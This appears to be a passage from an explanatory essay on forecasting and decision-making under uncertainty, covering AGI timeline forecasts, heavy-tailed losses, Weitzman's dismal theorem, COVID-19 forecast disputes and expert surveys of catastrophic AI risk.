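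Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* also notes that Anthropic's probability for AGI by that date is unclear. Some of the company's statements, such as "we expect", suggest a probability above 50 percent, but others don't. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, readers can't tell how badly the forecast failed, because a miss counts much less against a forecast of 30 percent than against one of 90 percent.

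### The choice of year in *AI 2027*

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and soon build systems far beyond human ability. At publication, Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Many readers nonetheless took the year in the title as the team's central forecast.

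Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began work in the summer of 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, published with the scenario, says the team kept that year after his median moved because 2027 was still his mode and changing it "would be annoying". A team member later added that they wanted the scenario to represent Kokotajlo's view rather than a compromise, and that the others found 2027 plausible enough to go along with it.

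In AXRP podcast episode *50* (2026), Lifland said that the team tried to describe what it thought most likely, whether that meant the median or the mode. They then had to fill in details that they knew were individually unlikely. He put the probability of the specific goals they gave their AI systems at perhaps 10 or 20 percent.

A scenario that assumes the most likely duration for every step tends to finish too early. Suppose that a technology requires three steps, and each takes one year with probability 0.6 or three years with probability 0.4, independently of the others. Choosing the more likely duration for each step gives a total of three years, but the chance that all three steps go this quickly is only 22 percent. The most likely total is five years, which is also the median, and the mean is 5.4 years.

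The mix of modes and medians later confused the press. When the AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model, several newspapers reported that the group had moved its predicted dates back. The group objected that some of them had compared the old mode with a new median, but admitted that it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode prominently. For Kokotajlo, that comparison gives a three-year delay, from 2027 to 2030. His median moved by only two years, from 2028 to 2030, and his mode by one, from 2027 to 2028.

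### Which summary, and of which event?

Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, has two much-cited questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is, loosely, AI that can do most of the mental work people do. The table shows the dates from Metaculus's list of AGI questions for July 26, 2026. Each date is the median of the users' combined forecast.

| Forecast | Event | Summary | Date |
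|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes four tests, including a Turing test and a school mathematics exam | Median | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | Median | October 2032 |
| Kokotajlo, March 2026 | AI that can match or beat the best experts in almost every kind of mental work | Median | 2030 |
| Lifland, January 2026 | The same | Median | January 2035 |
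| Ord, March 2026 | AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median | 2038 |

The AI Futures Project has updated its forecasts since, and its most recent update made them slightly earlier.

All five dates are medians, so the ten-year spread comes from differences in which events are forecast and who forecasts them. The two Metaculus dates are four years apart because the questions set different tests. Kokotajlo and Lifland work together and forecast the same event, yet their medians differ by more than four years. A headline that reads only "experts expect AGI by 2030" omits both kinds of difference.

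### Ord: plan for the whole distribution

Ord argues that planners should adopt a broad distribution rather than a short or long timeline. Well-informed people disagree about the date, and most of them are very unsure themselves. His own 80 percent interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He thinks most people would hear Kokotajlo's median of "4 years" as "between 3 and 5 years" and so miss most of what Kokotajlo believes.

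Ord's reasoning implies a simple loss function for long projects. A project keeps its full value if it finishes before transformative AI arrives and loses all of it otherwise, so its expected value is its full value multiplied by the chance that AI arrives after it finishes. A book, for example, needs about five years to have an effect. Ord sees a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive within that time, so the book's expected value is 80 percent of its full value.

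He also works out what Kokotajlo's forecast implies for each presidential term. The last column of this table follows by subtraction:

| Presidential term | Chance that AI arrives during the term | Chance that AI arrives after the term |
|---|---|---|
| Current, to January 2029 | 28% | 72% |
| Next, to January 2033 | 35% | 37% |
| The one after, to January 2037 | 13% | 24% |

On these figures, a project finishing in January 2033 has to be about twice as valuable as one finishing in January 2029, and one finishing in 2037 has to be three times as valuable. Ord thinks the best long projects meet these thresholds, because organisations and research fields can keep growing for years. A planner who considered only the most likely term would prepare for a case that has a 35 percent chance. She would have no hedge against an earlier arrival and would miss what she could achieve with more time.

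This loss function's weak point is that it counts a year of work the same whenever AI arrives. Ord himself accepts that work on AI safety is worth more now, while few people do it, and that this extra value can matter more than the risk of finishing too late.

### Greenblatt: weight each date by how much effort counts

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, centres his reply to Ord on this weighting. He agrees that the distribution should be broad, but thinks most people should still focus on short timelines. He puts the chance of full automation of AI research and development at about 25 percent within two and a half years and 50 percent within five. He argues that effort counts for more if AI comes early, because few people are working on the problem now, the danger is greater, and plans made today will still fit the circumstances. He also expects work aimed at an early arrival to be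 more useful if AI comes late than work aimed at a late arrival would be if AI comes early.

The argument has four quantities. Let *p* be the probability of an early arrival, and let *w* be the value of a well-aimed year of work if AI comes early, compared with 1 if it comes late. Work aimed at an early arrival keeps a share *s* of its value if AI comes late, and work aimed at a late arrival keeps a share *r* if AI comes early. Aiming early is then the better choice if

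p × w × (1 − r) > (1 − p) × (1 − s).

Suppose *s* is 0.6 and *r* is 0.2. With Greenblatt's 50 percent for the next five years, aiming early is better even if work counts for only a little more than half as much when AI arrives in that period as when it arrives later. With Ord's 20 percent, work has to count for more than twice as much in the early case. The comparison is rough because the two forecasts are for somewhat different events. Someone with Ord's forecast can therefore still accept Greenblatt's advice if they think work has enough extra value in the early case.

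One more person can use this rule to decide where to work, but everyone can't, because each new worker makes early-arrival work less neglected. Suppose instead that a whole community divides its effort, that the value of each kind of work rises with the logarithm of the effort spent on it, and that each kind helps only in the scenario it was meant for. The best share of effort for early-arrival work is then pw / (pw + 1 − p). If *w* is 3, that share is 43 percent with Ord's probability and 75 percent with Greenblatt's.

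Ord believes that professionals already working on AI risk lean strongly, perhaps too strongly, towards an early arrival, while governments and most academics do far too little to prepare for one. He and Greenblatt may therefore disagree less about dates than about how much other people are already doing to prepare for an early arrival, a question that arrival forecasts can't resolve.

Greenblatt says he usually publishes probabilities closer to his own view than to the one he holds after taking other experts into account, to keep forecasters from copying one another. His median after taking them into account is somewhat later. Even a clearly labelled median may therefore differ from the one its author would use for his own decisions.

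### Colbourn: make the 10 percent date the deadline

Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global pause in AGI development, argues in *AI Risk timelines* (2026) that the headline should be the year by which AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving, not the median. He also treats that year as the deadline for a treaty banning superintelligence, because he thinks AGI would soon lead to a superintelligence that could kill everyone. Writing in January, he put the date in 2026.

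Under the quantile rule, the 10 percent date is the right deadline if each year late is nine times as bad as each year early. Colbourn argues from the size of the stakes but gives no such ratio. If the ratio were 99 to 1, the deadline should be the 1 percent date, so high stakes are a reason to choose an early quantile, but not 10 percent in particular. The rule also assumes that being two years late is twice as bad as being one year late. If any lateness means extinction, the decision depends on how much risk each further year of delay adds and what would be lost by having the treaty earlier.

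The date is also open to doubt. Colbourn took it from the lower end of an 80 percent interval on a forecasting page, and he accepts that other forecasts put the 10 percent date in 2027. The commenter fergusq objects that the Metaculus questions behind such figures don't describe a dangerous system. Besides the Turing test, the easier question requires a system to pass a reading-comprehension test and a school mathematics exam, and to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge. None of these involves AI research, so passing them doesn't imply that a system could improve itself.

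Colbourn replied that one unified system has to pass every test, and that such a system would be general enough to do much else. But fergusq noted that a company could train a single neural network on just those tasks. Colbourn agreed but said nobody seemed to be doing it. The commenter suggested forecasting automated AI research directly, although that is hard to define. Another Metaculus question is about when an AI system could build a second system able to write speech-recognition software from scratch, and some users argue that existing models already can. Colbourn also warns that by the time anyone could confirm that AI can do top-level AI research, it might be too late to stop.

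Another commenter, Marcus Abramovitch, doubted that the chance of AGI in 2026 was above 10 percent. The end of the year won't settle that dispute, because even when a 10 percent forecast is well calibrated, the event fails to happen by the stated date nine times out of ten. A campaign that uses such dates as headlines should therefore expect to look wrong most of the time. Ord already worries that people will dismiss warnings about AI once a named year passes without AGI.

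### One date for a funder, a safety team and a legislator

Suppose all three accept Kokotajlo's forecast but receive only its median, 2030. The funder is considering a research programme that will finish in January 2033 and will be worthless if AI arrives first. The safety team has to set a deadline for its safeguards, and each year late is nine times as bad as a year early. The legislator has to choose the year a law takes effect, and for her a year late is as bad as a year early.

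If they read "2030" as "between 3 and 5 years from now", as Ord fears, two of them will go wrong:

| User | What the user needs | From Kokotajlo's full forecast | From "3 to 5 years" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | Chance that AI arrives after January 2033 | 37% | 0% |
| Safety team | 10 percent quantile | 2027 | 2029 |
| Legislator | Median | 2030 | 2030 |

The funder will reject a programme that might be well worth its cost, and the safety team will plan to be ready two years too late. Only the legislator can safely use the published number, because it happens to be the right one for her losses. Publishing the 10 percent date instead would suit the safety team but mislead the legislator, and neither date would give the funder the information she needs.

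A forecaster could serve all three with a precise description of the event and a short table of the chance that it arrives by the end of each of the next ten years. The funder would read off the chance for her completion date, and the other two would look for the year when the chance reaches 10 or 50 percent.

The legislator can also rely less on the forecast by writing a law that takes effect when a model reaches a stated level of ability, whatever the year. She would then need a reliable test for that ability, and would use the forecast mainly to decide how soon to pass the law and have the test ready. The median is too late for that purpose, as it is for the safety team.

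## Catastrophic losses and heavy tails

The word "catastrophe" covers three situations that call for different forecasts. If the loss is very large but fixed, knowing its probability is still enough. If the size of the loss is uncertain and perhaps unlimited, the decision depends on how quickly the probability falls as losses get larger. If the loss would end all later choices, its severity depends on what those choices would have been worth.

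### A fixed loss with a known probability

Suppose everyone on the expedition dies if the food runs out, a loss of K units, while each surplus week is a loss of 1 unit. With 4 weeks of food, the party has 2 surplus weeks with probability 0.6 and dies with probability 0.1, so the expected loss is 1.2 + 0.1K. With 20 weeks of food, nobody dies and the expected loss is 15.6. Carrying 20 weeks of food is therefore the right choice if the leader values the party's lives at more than 144 units.

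She needs the same kind of forecast even if K is larger. If she sets K at a million units, she should carry 20 weeks rather than 4 unless the chance of the long delay is below about 1 in 62,500. She should therefore pack the same amount whether that chance is 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000.

### Losses with no upper limit

The longest delay in the leader's forecast was 20 weeks. Suppose instead that the ship is at least 1 week late, and that the chance of a delay longer than *y* weeks is y^(−1.5). This is a *Pareto distribution* with a *tail exponent* of 1.5. It has a *heavy tail*, which means that the probability of more extreme values falls so slowly that the variance, or even the mean, can be infinite. A smaller exponent makes the tail heavier.

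The median delay is 1.6 weeks, but 1 delay in 100 is longer than 21.5 weeks and 1 in 1,000 is longer than 100 weeks. The mean of a Pareto distribution with exponent α above 1 is α/(α − 1) times the minimum, so the mean delay here is 3 weeks. The longest 1 percent of delays account for 22 percent of that mean.

The variance of the delay is infinite. If the forecaster averages the squared delay but counts only delays up to T weeks, she gets 3(√T − 1), which grows without limit as T increases. It is 27 when T is 100, 297 when T is 10,000 and 2,997 when T is a million. The expected squared error is therefore infinite for every amount of food the leader might carry.

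Oddly, the mean still tells her how much to pack. The difference between the squared errors of two actions *a* and *b* is

(y − a)² − (y − b)² = (b − a)(2y − a − b),

which is linear in *y* and has a finite average. Carrying 3 weeks of food beats carrying none by 9 units on average, and it beats every other amount too. But quadratic loss can no longer tell her whether to sail, because staying at home at any finite cost looks better than an infinite expected loss. She should probably conclude that quadratic loss exaggerates the harm from extreme delays.

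In general, the expected loss is the area under the curve that gives, for each amount, the chance of losing more than that amount. It is finite only if this chance falls fast enough. For a Pareto distribution, the condition compares the tail exponent with the rate at which the loss grows:

| How the loss grows with the outcome | Expected loss is finite if |
|---|---|
| Up to a fixed limit | Always |
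| In proportion to the outcome | The exponent is above 1 |
| With the square of the outcome | The exponent is above 2 |
| With the cube of the outcome | The exponent is above 3 |
| Exponentially, as under linex loss | Never |

A leader who loses 19 units for each missing week and 1 for each surplus week can therefore still use the quantile rule. The 95 percent quantile is 7.4 weeks, and her expected loss is 19.1 units.

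Even a finite mean can be very hard to estimate. With an exponent of 1.5, halving the typical error of a sample average takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for a normal distribution. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) reports that with an exponent of about 1.13, an average needs 10^14 observations to be as reliable as an average of 30 observations from a normal distribution. Cirillo's contribution to the survey *Forecasting* (2020) gives Taleb's cautious rule of thumb of treating anything with an exponent of 2.5 or less as unpredictable in practice. The rule concerns averages, and a forecaster can still learn the median of a heavy-tailed quantity from an ordinary amount of data.

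Heavy tails can come from ordinary uncertainty about growth. Taleb and colleagues point out that if a growth rate follows an exponential distribution, the resulting total follows a power law, like the Pareto distribution. Suppose an outbreak's daily growth rate is exponentially distributed with a mean of 10 percent. The tail exponent of the outbreak's size is then 10 divided by the number of days, so the variance is infinite after five days and the mean is infinite after ten. A real outbreak slows down as it runs out of people to infect, but it may be enormous by then.

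### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that a heavy tail can also arise because the forecaster doesn't know the spread of her distribution. He asked how much consumption people should give up today to guarantee one extra unit of consumption about two centuries from now. The answer depends on the *marginal utility* of future consumption, meaning the value of one more unit. This value rises as people become poorer. In his main model it is C^(−η), where C is future consumption relative to today's and η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, a value he finds plausible, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much to a society whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of today's level as it is at today's level.

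Suppose first that the logarithm of C is normally distributed with a known standard deviation. Marginal utility becomes huge when consumption is very low, but the probability of such low consumption shrinks faster than marginal utility grows, so expected marginal utility is finite.

Now suppose the forecaster has to estimate the standard deviation from a limited number of observations. Her predictive distribution then averages over every standard deviation that the data haven't ruled out, including some large ones. The result is a Student-t distribution, which looks much like a normal distribution in the middle but has tails that follow a power law. More observations raise the exponent of those tails but never make them normal.

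As the logarithm of consumption falls, marginal utility grows exponentially, while the probability in a power-law tail shrinks only as a power. Their product therefore eventually grows without bound, whatever the exponent. The table shows this for η = 2, with a central forecast of no change in consumption and a spread of 1 in the logarithm, which is very wide but makes the effect visible. The Student-t distribution has ten degrees of freedom, roughly what ten observations would give. The last two columns multiply marginal utility by the probability density, and the area under each resulting curve is the expected marginal utility.

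| Future consumption, relative to today | Marginal utility | Weighted by the normal density | Weighted by the Student-t density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5% | 55 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 0.7% | 22,000 | 0.03 | 8.7 |
| 0.005% | 485 million | Below 0.000000000001 | 353 |
| 0.0000002% | 2.4 × 10^17 | Practically zero | 120 million |

An analyst who uses a normal distribution can ignore outcomes in which consumption falls below 0.1 percent of today's level with almost no effect on her answer, but with a Student-t distribution, her answer grows as she lowers that cutoff.

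Weitzman's "dismal theorem" extends this to many other starting distributions, including some that would rule out extreme outcomes if the spread were known. He sets a minimum level of consumption and proves that, for any finite amount of data, expected marginal utility grows without limit as that minimum approaches zero.

To show why this matters for climate policy, he made what he called "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates" of extreme warming. He estimated from 22 studies cited by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 2007 that doubling carbon dioxide had a 5 percent chance of eventually warming the planet by more than 7°C and a 1 percent chance of warming it by more than 10°C. He then allowed for the carbon dioxide and methane that warming releases, for example from thawing permafrost. Eventual warming in his formula is 1.2/(1 − *g*), where *g* is the strength of the feedbacks,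 so a small addition to *g* raises warming far more when *g* is already close to 1. Adding 0.067 to *g* raises 7°C of warming to 11.5°C and 10°C to 22.6°C.

### Replies to the dismal theorem

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that Weitzman had made an important point about choosing distributions, but concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions that many uncertain situations don't meet. One condition is that marginal utility keeps rising steeply as consumption approaches zero. If utility is instead −e^(−C), where C is consumption, marginal utility never exceeds 1, so its expected value can't exceed 1 however heavy the distribution's tail is.

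The other condition is unlimited exposure. If consumption can't fall below some positive floor, marginal utility has a maximum and the infinity disappears. Weitzman accepts this and uses a floor in his own model, but he argues that the result then depends heavily on where the analyst puts the floor, which nobody knows. A forecaster can also remove the infinity by assuming that large spreads are extremely improbable, but then her answer depends on that assumption.

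He derives the floor from a number λ, the rate at which society would trade consumption against a small risk of its own destruction. With λ = 100, for example, it would accept an extra 0.1 percent risk in return for 10 percent more consumption. With η = 2, the share of consumption that society should pay to remove a probability *q* of destruction is qλ/(1 + qλ). Weitzman calculates that with λ = 1,000 and a probability of 0.5 percent, this share is about 83 percent. Other values of λ give very different answers:

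| λ | Share of consumption worth paying to remove a 0.5 percent risk |
|---|---|
| 100 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

A λ of about 100 fits studies of how people value risks to their own lives. Weitzman thinks the right value for civilisation is much higher, but has no way to measure it. Once the analyst has chosen λ, the problem again has a fixed loss with a known probability, and the result depends largely on the λ she chose.

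The theorem also doesn't show that society should give up everything it has, because the infinite value applies only to the first small amount of guaranteed future consumption. If a policy could guarantee 1 percent of today's consumption in every case, marginal utility with η = 2 could never exceed 10,000 times its current level, and further guarantees would have a finite value. It is doubtful whether any policy could guarantee even that much after a catastrophe.

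Nordhaus and Weitzman disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. In a later draft, Nordhaus (2010) describes the theorem as implying that tools such as cost-benefit analysis can't be used where its conditions hold. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to his simple basic ideas than to the technical details. The most useful of those ideas is that an analyst doesn't yet know what to recommend if her recommendation changes when she moves a floor or cutoff she chose for convenience. This applies even when no quantity is infinite.

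### Losses that end all later choices

Suppose a shipping company makes one voyage a year. The safe route earns 1 unit. A faster route earns 2 units, but each year it has a 1 percent chance of destroying the ship, and the company with it, before that year's earnings arrive. Considered one year at a time, the fast route is clearly better, since its expected earnings are 1.98 units. Over a longer period the comparison changes:

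| Years | Total from always taking the safe route | Expected total from always taking the fast route |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 18.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 125.5 |
| 200 | 200 | 171.5 |
| 500 | 500 | 196.7 |

Taking the fast route this year adds 0.98 units to expected earnings but lowers the expected value of the company's future earnings by 1 percent. It is worth taking only if the future earnings are worth less than 98 units. If the company will close on a fixed date, it should take the safe route until 68 years remain and the fast route after that. The owner therefore needs two numbers, the chance of destruction and the value of the future earnings. That value changes from year to year even if the chance of destruction stays the same.

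Taleb and colleagues compare such choices to Russian roulette and conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can't handle them. The shipping example supports the narrower claim that the analysis fails if it takes one round at a time, but gives a sensible answer if it counts the lost future and that future has a finite value. If the loss is human extinction, the value of the future is vast and uncertain, so the problem of unlimited losses returns. People also can't learn from such a loss.

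### Point forecasts of pandemic deaths

A 2020 dispute about COVID-19 concerned both heavy tails and ruin. In *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) listed predictions that had gone badly wrong. One model predicted over 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia's reopening, but 896 people died. New York's governor said the state might need up to 140,000 hospital beds, but Ioannidis and colleagues cite 18,569 patients in hospital on April 10. They blamed poor data, wrong assumptions, groupthink and the tendency to publicise extreme forecasts, among other things.

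Taleb and colleagues replied that the forecasters and their critics were both wrong, because a single number is a poor description of a pandemic even if it turns out to be right. In earlier work, Cirillo and Taleb had examined 72 historical epidemics and estimated a tail exponent below 1, which means that the mean number of deaths wouldn't exist if deaths had no upper limit. The world's population does limit them, but this doesn't help a forecaster much, because the mean then depends mostly on a limit that no epidemic has come near. Suppose the exponent is 0.5, the smallest epidemic in the record kills 1,000 people and the largest possible one kills 8 billion. The median is then 4,000 deaths and the mean is 5.7 million. If the largest possible epidemic kills 80 million instead, the median stays at 4,000 but the mean falls to about 560,000.

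Ioannidis and colleagues objected that the sample of 72 epidemics had "astounding selection bias" because it consisted of the most noticed ones. Thousands of other outbreaks may have killed more than 1,000 people without being recorded. The dataset, for example, includes no epidemic that began in sub-Saharan Africa before 1920. Taleb and colleagues answered that a study of extremes has to select extreme events, and that random samples of 30 of the 72 epidemics gave similar exponents.

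Each side is right about a different quantity. Suppose the record misses 99 of every 100 outbreaks, and all the missing ones are small. The chance that a new outbreak will kill more than a million people is then a hundredth of the estimate from the record, but the tail exponent is unchanged. The objection therefore matters a great deal to someone deciding how to respond to a newly detected virus, but much less to someone asking how bad the worst pandemics can be. Resampling the 72 epidemics can't correct the estimated chance, because it doesn't add the missing outbreaks.

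Ioannidis and colleagues agreed with Taleb and colleagues about point forecasts, writing that serious modellers would never use one to summarise a skewed distribution. The two groups disagreed about how to respond to the virus. Taleb and colleagues argued that waiting for better data is dangerous when a harm multiplies, and compared early precautions to wearing a seat belt or buying fire insurance. Ioannidis and colleagues accepted drastic measures at the start, when tens of millions of deaths seemed possible, but not prolonging them once better data arrived. They pointed out that a seat belt costs almost nothing, while a long lockdown might be like paying more for fire insurance than the house is worth. They wanted analysts who consider extreme numbers of deaths from the virus to also consider extreme harms from the lockdown.

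In *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, a blog post on both papers, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2020) agreed with Taleb about point forecasts but added that "distributional forecasts are really hard". He also noted that in April 2020 Ioannidis himself had estimated fewer than 40,000 American deaths that season. Ioannidis and colleagues acknowledged in their published paper that some of his forecasts had failed. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* reports that the disease eventually killed more than a million Americans, though over much longer than one season.

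Later evidence supports Gelman's warning. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases from 24 teams. During the growth phases of three large waves, when forecasts mattered most, fewer than half of the 95 percent prediction intervals contained the actual number of cases, even though the forecasts were for no more than four weeks ahead. A planner who had asked for a distribution instead of a single number would often still have been badly surprised.

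Some forecasts also missed because people reacted to them. If a forecast frightens people into staying at home, fewer of them die than it predicted. Taleb and colleagues argue that nobody can then judge the forecast by its accuracy alone. This is a fair defence of a warning about what would happen if nobody responded, but it makes a bad forecast hard to tell from a useful one.

### What a quantile leaves out

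When the mean is useless, a high quantile is an incomplete substitute because it gives no information about what lies beyond it. The 90 percent quantile of the supply ship's delay is 4 weeks, and it would still be 4 weeks if the long delay were 200 weeks instead of 20. A forecast of the chance of exceeding a threshold also leaves out how far the outcome might exceed it. Taleb and colleagues criticise yes-or-no forecasting for this reason, since a small error in a probability can mean a large error in the loss.

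*Expected shortfall*, also called conditional value-at-risk, partly addresses this problem by averaging the worst 10 percent or 1 percent of cases. For the ship with the Pareto delay, the 99 percent quantile is 21.5 weeks and the expected shortfall is 64.6 weeks, three times as long. For a normal distribution with a mean of zero, the expected shortfall at this level is only about 15 percent larger than the quantile. A large ratio between the two is therefore a useful sign of a heavy tail. If the tail exponent is 1 or less, however, the expected shortfall is infinite.

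A small example shows why, as Gneiting proved, expected shortfall has no consistent scoring rule. Take the worst 10 percent of cases, and consider two forecasts:

- The loss is certain to be 10. The expected shortfall is 10.
- The loss is 20 with probability 0.05 and otherwise zero. Half of the worst cases have a loss of 20 and half have none, so the expected shortfall is again 10.

If a scoring rule rewarded forecasters for reporting their expected shortfall, 10 would be the best report under either forecast. It would also be the best report for someone who thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right, because her expected penalty is the average of the expected penalties under each. But in her combined distribution, the worst 10 percent consists of a 2.5 percent chance of losing 20 and a 7.5 percent chance of losing 10. Her expected shortfall is therefore 12.5, yet the rule would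 reward her for reporting 10.

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, note a way round this problem. Fissler and Ziegel proved in 2016 that a scoring rule can reward accurate forecasts of expected shortfall if the forecaster also reports the quantile. This works because, once the quantile is fixed, the expected shortfall is the quantile plus a multiple of the average excess over it, and scoring rules can reward accurate forecasts of averages. Anyone who asks for expected shortfall should therefore ask for the quantile too.

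### Why past data say little about the tail

Even with the right scoring rule, a track record may not separate good forecasts of extremes from bad ones. Suppose an engineer forecasts the highest flood of each year, and the level she gives as her 99.9 percent quantile really has a 1 percent chance of being exceeded, so she understates the risk tenfold. The chance that no flood exceeds that level in 50 years is 61 percent, compared with 95 percent if her forecast is right, so 50 years without such a flood is weak evidence that her forecast is right.

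Brehmer and Strokorb prove a stronger result about the tail itself, which holds even with unlimited data. They consider *proper scoring rules*, which grade a whole predictive distribution and give an honest forecaster the lowest expected penalty. Suppose the true distribution is normal, and a forecaster reports the same normal distribution except for a one-in-a-million chance that the outcome comes from a Pareto distribution with exponent 1.5. Her forecast has infinite variance, although the true variance is finite. Yet her expected score is worse by at most about a millionth of the extra penalty for reporting the normal distribution when the Pareto is true. That penalty is fixed, so she can bring the difference as close to zero as she likes by shrinking the Pareto share, while the tail exponent stays at 1.5.

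The reverse error is more dangerous. If outcomes come from the mixture but her forecast is normal, there is a 99 percent chance that 10,000 outcomes will include none from the Pareto part, and she will look like an excellent forecaster until one occurs.

Taleb and colleagues are more optimistic about estimating tail exponents, and call the methods for doing so "quite potent". They cite the Netherlands, which builds its dikes for modelled extremes rather than for the average sea level. Their claim is compatible with Brehmer and Strokorb's proof, because an estimate of the exponent assumes that the power law seen in the largest observations continues beyond them, and scores on past forecasts can't confirm that assumption.

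Brehmer and Strokorb see some hope in less extreme measures, such as a high quantile or an expected shortfall, which scoring rules handle better. Decision makers often use a tail exponent only as a step towards one of these. Even then, *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) cautions that evaluating forecasts of rare events can take large samples. Where the record is short, a user has to judge a tail forecast more by the reasons behind it, such as the physics of floods or the biology of a virus, than by its past score.

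### When tiny probabilities would decide everything

If losses have no limit, anyone can outweigh an ordinary consideration by describing a large enough catastrophe. A one-in-a-trillion chance of losing 10^15 units has an expected loss of 1,000 units, the same as losing 1,000 units for certain. Weitzman asks whether his own principle would "freeze all progress if taken too literally". Ioannidis and colleagues raise a similar objection to Taleb. They argue that there is no single worst case, only more and more extreme quantiles, and ask whether people should prepare for an event with a 0.1 percent chance or a 0.000000000001 percent chance. They say Taleb's reasoning implies that the authorities should evacuate the volcanic island of Santorini.

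One reply is to treat probabilities below some cutoff as zero. Weitzman considers such cutoffs arbitrary. They also fail when many small risks add up. Someone who ignores every one-in-a-million danger will ignore 10,000 independent dangers that together have about a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster.

Another is to put a limit on the loss. If no loss can exceed a million units, a one-in-a-trillion chance adds at most a millionth of a unit to the expected loss. But the decision maker then treats all outcomes beyond the limit as equally bad, so she would pay nothing to make a catastrophe kill far fewer people if the outcome would still be beyond the limit. She also has to choose the limit, and that choice determines how much she pays for protection, as the table for λ showed.

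A third reply is that precautions can carry extreme risks too. Weitzman asks how the extreme risks of climate change compare with those of nuclear power and of deliberate interventions in the climate, and Ioannidis and colleagues ask the same about lockdowns. A measure that lowers the chance of one vast loss by one in a billion may raise the chance of another by two in a billion, and nobody could estimate either figure. Nothing guarantees that these effects cancel exactly, and when the stakes are vast enough, even a tiny difference between them would decide whether the measure is worth taking.

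The most practical reply is to ask what evidence supports the probability. Weitzman compares climate change with genetically modified crops and asteroids. He thinks it implausible that modified crops will overrun wild plants, because countless genetic changes have already been through natural selection. For asteroids, orbits and past collisions show that the probability is very small. He sees no comparable reason to rule out extreme warming. Taleb and colleagues likewise limit their precautionary rule to harms that multiply and threaten a whole system. These tests require judgement, and people will disagree about the results, but under them a disaster does not warrant preparation just because someone can describe it.

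The objection is strongest against unlimited losses whose probabilities nobody has grounds for estimating. It has little force against Weitzman's estimates of 1 and 5 percent for the probability of extreme warming, or against the expedition leader's 10 percent chance of a 20-week delay. She can ignore one-in-a-trillion disasters and still have reason to carry 20 weeks of food.

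## How tail risks from AI are forecast, and how far the forecasts can be checked

A *tail-risk forecast* estimates the probability or size of an unlikely but very large harm. Flood forecasters can use a long record of river levels. AI has not yet caused a catastrophe on a global scale, so forecasters of AI risk need other evidence. Some ask experts, some break a possible attack into steps and estimate each one, and some extrapolate from tests of existing models. AI systems have also become good enough at forecasting to make some of these estimates.

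### Asking a panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the second survey included 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the ninth survey, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026.

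One question asked for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. Panellists answered it for two hypothetical worlds. In the slow one, AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities:

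| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but by 2030 the risk in the rapid world is more than twelve times as high. The ratio doesn't measure the effect of speeding up AI, because a world with rapid progress may differ in other ways, such as having weaker regulation. The institute claims only to have partially identified the additional risk.

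The overall risk by 2100 is the average of the risks under rapid and slow progress, weighted by the probability of each. If rapid progress has a 30 percent chance and slow progress has a 70 percent chance, the overall risk is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 percent. If the chance of rapid progress is only 10 percent, the overall risk falls to 2.8 percent.

The organisers of an earlier LEAP survey tried to measure such weights indirectly. They asked panellists what share of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best description of AI in 2030, because they could score the answers. Suppose a panellist sees a 20 percent chance of rapid progress, and expects 80 percent of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens and 10 percent if it doesn't. She should answer 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 10 = 24 percent, even though her probability is 20 percent. *Explaining a subtle but important error in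 the LEAP survey* criticises the organisers for treating such answers as probabilities. They corrected the wording but held that the main findings still stood.

Definitions affect these forecasts as much as weights do. *Prioritizing risks from AI* reports another survey, in which experts gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if current trends continued. These figures are not directly comparable with LEAP's 0.08 and 1 percent, because they are means and because the survey counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe.

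### One number from many experts

LEAP's published medians put only loose limits on the means. If the median is 10 percent, at least half of the experts said 10 percent or more, so the mean can't be below 5 percent. It could be as high as 55 percent if nearly half of them were certain of catastrophe and the rest said 10 percent. For the median of 0.08 percent, the mean could be from 0.04 to about 50 percent. Disagreement on this panel is large. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that it accounted for roughly half of the total variation in experts' forecasts in the early surveys, and that the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty.

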